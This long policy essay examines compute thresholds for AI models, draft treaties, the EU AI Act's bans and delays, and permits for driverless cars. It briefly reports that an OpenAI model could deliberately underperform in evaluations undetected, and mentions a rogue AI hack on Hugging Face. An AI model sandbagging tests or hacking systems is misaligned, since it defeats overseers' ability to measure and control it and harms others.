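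The newer draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. The ban is strict enough to prevent anyone from again training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low.

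A treaty like this cannot rely on developers' own figures, so it would track the chips instead. Governments would locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would follow new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections.

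The limit of 16 chips fits the two thresholds fairly well. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but five years to reach 10^24. A hidden group could train a small model without approval, but training a banned one would take years unless the group had many more chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, risks leaking secrets to inspectors, and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

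Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed much looser caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and require developers to register those above 10^25. He would also limit running systems to 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, because a training cap would not stop a developer with enough chips from running an existing model extremely fast. Security hardware built into the chips would prevent large clusters from working without a licence, which a regulator would renew at intervals.

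| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Consequence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 | Report to the government | Developer |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission and take on extra duties | Developer, with the Commission able to add models |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report incidents | Developer |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^22 | Obtain approval and accept monitoring | Inspectors who track chips |
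| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^24 | Do not train | Inspectors who track chips |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Do not train | Regulator, through licensed chips |

### How a fixed number loses its bite

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year as developers improve their algorithms and data. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years.

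| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Thresholds that no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | None |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | California and New York |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | The EU's as well |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | The draft treaty's ban as well |
| 6 | 2.1 × 10^21 | The draft treaty's approval rule as well |

The estimate is uncertain, and progress probably differs from one skill to another, but a slower rate only delays the problem. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and after 25 months if it improves threefold.

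Leading developers mostly use these savings to build more capable models, so their newest products could stay above a threshold for years. The decline in required compute matters first for other developers. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If a similar model took 10^26 operations to train (an invented figure), a developer with average methods could match it in late 2028 with under 3% of that compute, and no American state would require the developer to disclose anything about it.

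Efficiency gains weaken a hard cap more than a reporting duty, because any system that can be trained with less compute than the cap becomes legal to build. If efficiency rose sixfold a year for two years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is nine times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues recognise this, so their treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The research ban would be far harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because inspectors would depend mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

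### Anthropic's disclosure and the laws set at 10^26

Even leading models can fall below the American thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4 and attributed it to rapid progress in algorithms.

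Whether the law covers those models depends on what counts as training. SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by moving computation from pretraining to later stages.

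Kaplan's figure apparently covers all training. If it covered only pretraining, this wording would apply to many Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure included later training, and quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models "used considerably less" than 10^26. On that reading, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under Californian law, and Anthropic would have no legal duty to publish a transparency report when releasing one, however capable it was.

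Anthropic probably remains covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer in California once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the line, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 while some of the smaller Opus models did not. Anthropic also voluntarily publishes safety information about its models and has written a framework to comply with SB 53. The law would fail more completely with a developer that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never trained a model above 10^26, because that developer would not be covered even if it led the world.

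Another gap in the wording concerns distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to generate training text for a new, smaller one. SB 53 counts the compute used for later changes to an existing model but does not mention the compute that went into a separate model's output. The EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text closer to California's.

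The disclosure affects the proposed caps very differently. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 is more than ten times the compute used for most of the year's Claude models, so it would have allowed them. Scher and colleagues' limit is a hundredth of 10^26, so Kaplan's figure does not show that a frontier model could fit under it. But the figure suggests that secret projects need less hardware than people thought. backslashN considers this very bad news for treaties that rely on tracking chips, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot. Both are commenting on a brief statement, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

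### Repairing the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold every year. A law could set it at 10^26 and divide it by six each January. If progress were only threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years and would catch many harmless models. Regular review avoids this error but takes longer. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

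A lower threshold also covers more companies. In October, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written and that set the threshold at 10^25 operations. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold, and that the cost of compliance would favour richer laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's figure, published four days later, weakens the comparison, since most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold. Sacks's concern about small companies still holds, because more start-ups will be able to afford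 10^25 operations as chips get cheaper, and an expensive duty could hurt them badly.

A threshold based on the developer's size, such as its revenue, keeps a company from escaping regulation by finding a better algorithm. California and New York already use revenue to decide which developers face their heaviest duties. But a revenue threshold misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet. Research spending is a better measure of such a laboratory, although its accountants would have some say in what counts as research.

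Others propose measuring capability itself. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later.

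Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create alignment risks. He would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI, and would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

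Capability tests track the actual danger more closely than compute does, but they lack its advantages, because nobody can run them before training and their results need interpretation. Anthropic struggled for years to decide what its biology tests meant, and Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. So compute probably works best as a simple first filter, combined with a capability test that can bring in models below the compute threshold. The EU Act already allows something like this, because the Commission can designate smaller models.

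### Limiting what developers do with their chips

Newer proposals limit how much compute a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of the size of any one model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used for this purpose from 66% to 20% and uses about half of its compute to serve customers. The limit covers experiments as well as large training runs, so a developer cannot avoid it by training several smaller models. It also addresses the problem OpenAI had in August 2026, when the company restricted Astra and researchers moved to other models.

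Each company would log all its computing work in a database, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how long and for what purpose. Dean and Larsen think this basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6%.

Somebody must still decide which work makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be easy to enforce. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety research and on customers. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly including work does less harm than wrongly leaving it out.

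SB 27, a bill put before California's legislature in December 2026, would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research from April 1, 2027, and would add a waiting period for new models. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. The draft leaves the percentage blank. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

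Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, also support the bill, and advised one of its sponsors, but they think its fixed threshold could defeat much of its purpose. The waiting period and the cap cover only models above 10^25, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Algorithms may already be improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform the larger, older models that the waiting period would leave available. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. They also object that developers could choose how to measure their own compute, and that independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap does.

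The pressure to change state law has so far come largely from people who want it stronger. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies have more often weakened their pledges under pressure. A legislature doesn't lose sales when it tightens a rule, although the state may lose investment.

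### New York's pause on data centres

A government can also limit computing power by restricting the data centres that house the chips. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stopped new permits for large data centres for a year. It was the country's first statewide pause, according to the Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). She cited electricity bills, water and noise as her reasons, and did not present the order as a limit on dangerous AI.

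The order suspends state environmental permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). It exempts projects that already had permission to start building, as well as facilities tied to biomedical research, manufacturing and certain other uses. During the pause, the state must study the effects of large data centres and develop a standard environmental assessment. Hughes and Chayes (2026) reported in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* that data centres will also have to generate their own power or pay a premium to use the grid.

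The threshold covers most of the data-centre proposals awaiting the state's grid operator, but it permits a lot of computing. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 50 megawatts can run about 35,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks, and newer chips would take less time. A developer could therefore build a new data centre just under the limit and use it to train a model that New York's own RAISE Act classes as frontier.

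Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. Business groups and construction unions said the jobs would go to other states. Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association, a business group, argued that the global AI race "will not pause for New York". She is probably right that a pause in one state mostly moves construction elsewhere. That makes it a weak limit on the growth of AI, though it can still effectively limit New York's water and electricity use. Environmental groups welcomed the order but wanted lasting protections, and one complained that it left out smaller data centres that residents had also opposed.

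The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. It would impose a one-year ban on data centres that use 20 megawatts or more, and set efficiency standards for projects above one megawatt. Hochul's office said she had acted by executive order to move more quickly and might still sign the bill. She had not signed it by August 4, according to *AI Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker. The one-year order runs until July 2027. Until then, a governor under pressure from developers could withdraw it without a vote, whereas repealing the bill, once signed, would take another act of the legislature.

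## The EU AI Act's bans and its postponed duties

Besides setting a compute threshold for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices and permits a longer list of "high-risk" uses only if companies meet certain duties. In July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to apply, the EU amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment kept every ban and added a new one.

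### What the Act bans

The bans in Article 5 are scope limits and have applied since February 2, 2025. One prohibits employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not use software that judges from workers' voices whether they are bored.

Outside work and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the bans, records that several respondents to a consultation wanted to extend the ban to areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people. Such evidence could hardly have existed, because those duties had not yet applied to anyone.

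Another ban covers live facial recognition by police in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. It has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). They normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions.

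The ban covers the use of such systems but not their sale, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out. It also does not cover searches of recorded footage, which count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who run a targeted search must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, with some exceptions. The EU has postponed that duty to December 2027. Until then, the Act restricts how police identify faces in live footage but not in recordings, although data protection law still applies to both.

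### Human oversight of high-risk systems

One group of high-risk systems covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border management and justice. The other covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Developers must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and show that the system complies before they sell it.

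They must also make human oversight possible, which limits autonomy. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

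Human oversight under Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 1,000 job applicants and interviews the top 20. A recruiter who understands the software and can change or discard its ranking may satisfy much of the article, even if nobody reads the other 980 applications.

The requirement is stricter for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to the Act's explanation as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the check disproportionate. This is a large gap, since a false match by the police can lead to a wrongful arrest.

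Article 14 is closer to a principle than a rule. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button. To find out whether the overseers notice mistakes, a tester might slip 100 wrong recommendations into the overseers' normal work and count how many they correct. Article 14 doesn't set a passing score, so someone would have to decide whether 60 was enough.

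Many companies have not got as far as the checklist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

European standards bodies were supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that followed their technical standards could presume it had met the corresponding duties. The standards were due in 2025 but were late.

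### The pressure for a delay

The Act came under pressure from politicians and companies in 2025. In February, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

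Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). By then it was clear that the standards would not be ready for August 2026, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the duties. The Commission would also miss the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and it was still preparing them in May.

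The Commission wanted the duties for uses such as hiring and policing to begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. The duties could have started earlier under this plan, but companies would not have known when to expect them. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

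Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of talks. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that an exemption for machinery followed lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

It is hard to tell how much American criticism contributed to the delay. The amendment's preamble attributes it to late standards and missing authorities, but would be unlikely to mention pressure from Washington even if that had played a part. European companies and governments had publicly asked for a delay, and their requests and the late standards are enough to explain it.

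### What the amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 27, 2026, and changed much more than the AI Act's dates.

| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Duties begin August 2, 2026 | Duties begin December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties begin August 2, 2027 | Duties begin August 2, 2028 |
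| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Machinery law applies instead, and the Commission must add similar requirements to it by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support learning but need not guarantee any level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Required from August 2, 2026 | Generators already on the market have until December 2, 2026 |
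| AI-generated sexual images of real people | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026, unless the person consents |

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The amendment strengthened the Act in other respects. The Commission's AI Office gained sole responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It also supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. It can inspect premises, demand access to the AI and impose fines.

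The postponement could last much longer than 16 months for some products. The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment makes clear that a company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones. The maker of a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. Under the old date, the tool would have had to comply from its launch.

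Developers update software often, so many products will probably lose this exemption. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The bans apply to both old and new systems.

### The ban on nudification apps

EU lawmakers agreed to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, after global outrage over sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot (Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026)). The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A companion clause bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

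Companies may not sell an AI system designed for either purpose. They also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. These might include filtering requests, checking the output and responding to reports of misuse. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material.

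For the maker of a general image generator, this ban therefore works much like a duty. The EU gave such companies about four months to comply and did not wait for a technical standard. That somewhat weakens the argument that the high-risk duties could not begin without standards. But preventing one kind of image is a much narrower task than meeting requirements on data, record-keeping and oversight in eight areas.

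### Why the bans survived

Already being in force helped protect the bans. Lawmakers can quietly postpone a rule that has not taken effect, but they would have had to repeal the bans openly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the duty to ensure that staff understood AI took effect on the same day, and lawmakers still weakened it.

The burden of compliance is a better way to distinguish the bans from the duties. Most companies can obey the bans by avoiding the banned practices, which requires no technical standard or outside assessor. The duty to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, by contrast, applied to every company that developed or used it, and the amendment's preamble cites the burden on smaller businesses.

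The bans probably also threaten less revenue than the postponed duties do. Software for hiring, lending and insurance has many customers, while few companies depend on reading employees' emotions. The ban on live facial recognition mainly restricts governments, which gave themselves three exceptions when they negotiated it.

Companies seem to have objected mostly to the work of complying and the deadline, not to what the Act covers. Most of the 547 responses to the Commission's mid-2025 consultation did not ask it to remove any ban, and most did not ask it to remove any high-risk use.

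The best explanation for why lawmakers added a ban is that the victims were easy to see. In May 2025, most of the countries at a meeting on the subject saw no need to change the list of bans. A year later, after the Grok scandal, they agreed to extend it. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said the apps hurt "real people, overwhelmingly women" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The victims of high-risk systems are harder to see. A rejected job applicant seldom learns that software ranked her low. The Commission's review includes cases in which an algorithm wrongly flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud, but such cases rarely cause an international scandal.

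The older bans have not faced comparable pressure, since there was no strong campaign to repeal them. Their survival is therefore only modest evidence that bans are stronger than duties.

### Practical delay or retreat

The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment as a practical repair that will make the Act easier for businesses to implement while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the duties required, and might have had to pay to redo the work once the standards appeared. Many countries had no authority ready to check the results. A deadline that produces a lot of paperwork and little oversight can discredit a law. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, since much of the Act still applies on schedule.

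AI Law Wiki calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. In November 2025, more than 100 civil-society groups warned that the wider package of digital reforms the Commission was preparing would dismantle important protections.

More than the 16-month delay supports their case. Company representatives sit on the committees that write the standards, so tying a rule's start date to those standards gives the industry some influence over when the rule begins. The delay also lets more products qualify for the exemption for existing systems. And late standards cannot explain why lawmakers weakened the duty on staff knowledge or moved machinery to a separate law. Officials justified those changes by citing the burden on companies and overlap with other rules, which are reasons to regulate less under this Act rather than to allow more time.

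The Commission is right that the original date had become impractical, but the EU was itself responsible for much of the unpreparedness. The high-risk duties did not hold, because lawmakers postponed them just before companies would have had to bear the cost. In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers tell the Commission to have its guidance and other support ready in time "to avoid further delays", but they can still change the dates again. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare, and if enough of them are unprepared in 2027, lawmakers will have another reason to postpone.

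### Whether anyone enforces the bans

A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the rule on marking AI-generated content is €15 million or 3% (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A year after the bans began, however, no authority had announced any action under them, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The forum says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, while the Commission's review gives August 2026 as the date for the rules on enforcement. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities their powers to investigate. In May 2026, countries were still choosing the authorities that would use those powers.

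The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)), so for 18 months before that the bans relied mainly on voluntary compliance. Four months is a short time to investigate and penalise a company, so the lack of cases in the first year is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

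Nobody has measured that compliance well. The Commission's review of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 found some that the bans might cover, including live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. But the incidents came from around the world, many happened before the bans began, and the database relied mostly on news reports. The incidents show that companies and governments wanted to do what the EU had banned, but they can't be used to work out how many in Europe stopped.

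The nudification ban may be an early test of enforcement. Grok is built into X, which the EU has designated as one of the largest online platforms, so the AI Office would handle a case against Grok's developer. If users can still easily make nudified images with Grok, the AI Office will have to decide whether to act against a prominent American company.

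## Fleet caps and permits for driverless cars

American rules for driverless cars contain all three kinds of formal limit, and regulators have enforced some of them against a large company. State permits limit where and when a car may drive itself and specify whether a person must be ready to take over. Federal law caps how many cars of certain unusual designs a manufacturer may put on the road, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) administers the cap.

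### Where a car may drive, and who must be ready to take over

Engineers describe a driverless car's scope by its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle's domain might be the dry streets of a single district, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The domain is only the manufacturer's description of its product until a regulator makes it a formal limit by writing it into a permit.

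For autonomy, the industry uses six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives within its domain | Takes over when the car asks |
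| 4 | Drives within its domain and stops safely by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, within the domain |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

These levels, like those Feng and colleagues proposed for AI agents, describe the person's role rather than the system's skill. A Level 4 shuttle that can drive only in one quiet district may drive worse than a Level 2 car that can handle motorways across the country under supervision. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

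### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company must state its cars' operational design domain, and the cars may not drive themselves outside it. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. InsideEVs reported in 2026 that Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, already had federal approval but would still need permits from both state agencies to start a paid service in California.

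Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), went through these stages first. The DMV let it test without a driver in October 2020. In September 2021 it received a deployment permit for certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and in weather no worse than light rain or fog. In June 2022 the commission allowed it to charge fares, and the service began with 30 cars.

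### The federal cap of 2,500

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the agency may check afterwards. Many of the standards assume a human driver and require, for example, mirrors and a foot brake. A company that wants to leave these out can apply for a temporary exemption. One ground is that the standards would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US statutes, an exemption on this ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, although the manufacturer can apply to renew it.

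NHTSA can attach whatever terms it considers appropriate to an exemption, according to the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), but only Congress can raise the cap on exempt vehicles. Similarly, only San Francisco's Board of Supervisors can raise the city's cap on delivery robots.

Most robotaxis fall outside the cap because they are ordinary cars with added sensors and software. They keep their steering wheels and pedals, so they still meet the standards even if nobody uses those controls. Cruise used Chevrolet Bolts, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, built most of its fleet from Jaguars. Federal law did not limit how many of these cars either company could run.

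### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way, but the state had the authority to decide.

Cruise was then running about 100 driverless cars by day and 300 at night. On August 17 one of them, with a passenger aboard, collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, during an investigation. Cruise agreed.

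On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met officials the following day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that the agency learned of the dragging later from another government agency. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had probably tried to play the whole video, possibly with a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. On either account, Cruise knew about the dragging and did not point it out to the DMV.

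The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

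Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. These were small sums compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension was therefore not the only cause of the closure, but because of it Cruise lost its main market and a year in which Waymo kept growing.

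### What slowed Cruise, and what acted only after harm

The staged permits slowed Cruise before anyone was badly hurt. Almost three years passed between its first test without a driver and permission to sell rides all day across the city, and for much of that time its public service ran only at night. The restrictions cost Cruise revenue, but they held until the state lifted them because Cruise could not relax them on its own.

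The August cut came after one accident and before a much worse one in October. Halving the fleet roughly halves the chance that some car will encounter a rare situation on a given night, but every remaining car runs the same software, and the October collision involved only one of them. No plausible fleet size would have ruled out that collision, but a better test of how the software behaved after hitting someone might have prevented the car from dragging the person it hit.

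The suspension came only after harm, but it was the strongest of the limits. Cruise could not rewrite its permit or run driverless cars without one, whereas an AI company can rewrite or drop a voluntary safety policy. Because Cruise had a duty to give the DMV accurate information, the agency could act on the concealment as well as the crash.

California has since tried to add measures between a request and a full suspension. Since July 1, 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, police had no driver to ticket. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must relay the order to its fleet within two minutes. Draft rules that the DMV published in 2025 proposed intermediate penalties, such as limiting a company's fleet or operating area. With that power,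 the DMV could have ordered the fleet cut that it had to request from Cruise.

### Expansion and recalls in 2026

Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company doesn't publish its fleet size for each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for all cities total at least 3,600 cars.

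Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Faults have spread as more driverless cars have entered service. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall for more than 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, sent developers a letter telling them to "immediately focus" on a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). San Francisco's fire department had made a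 similar complaint three years earlier. After Morrison's letter, Zoox recalled all 105 cars in its fleet because they might not detect heavy smoke.

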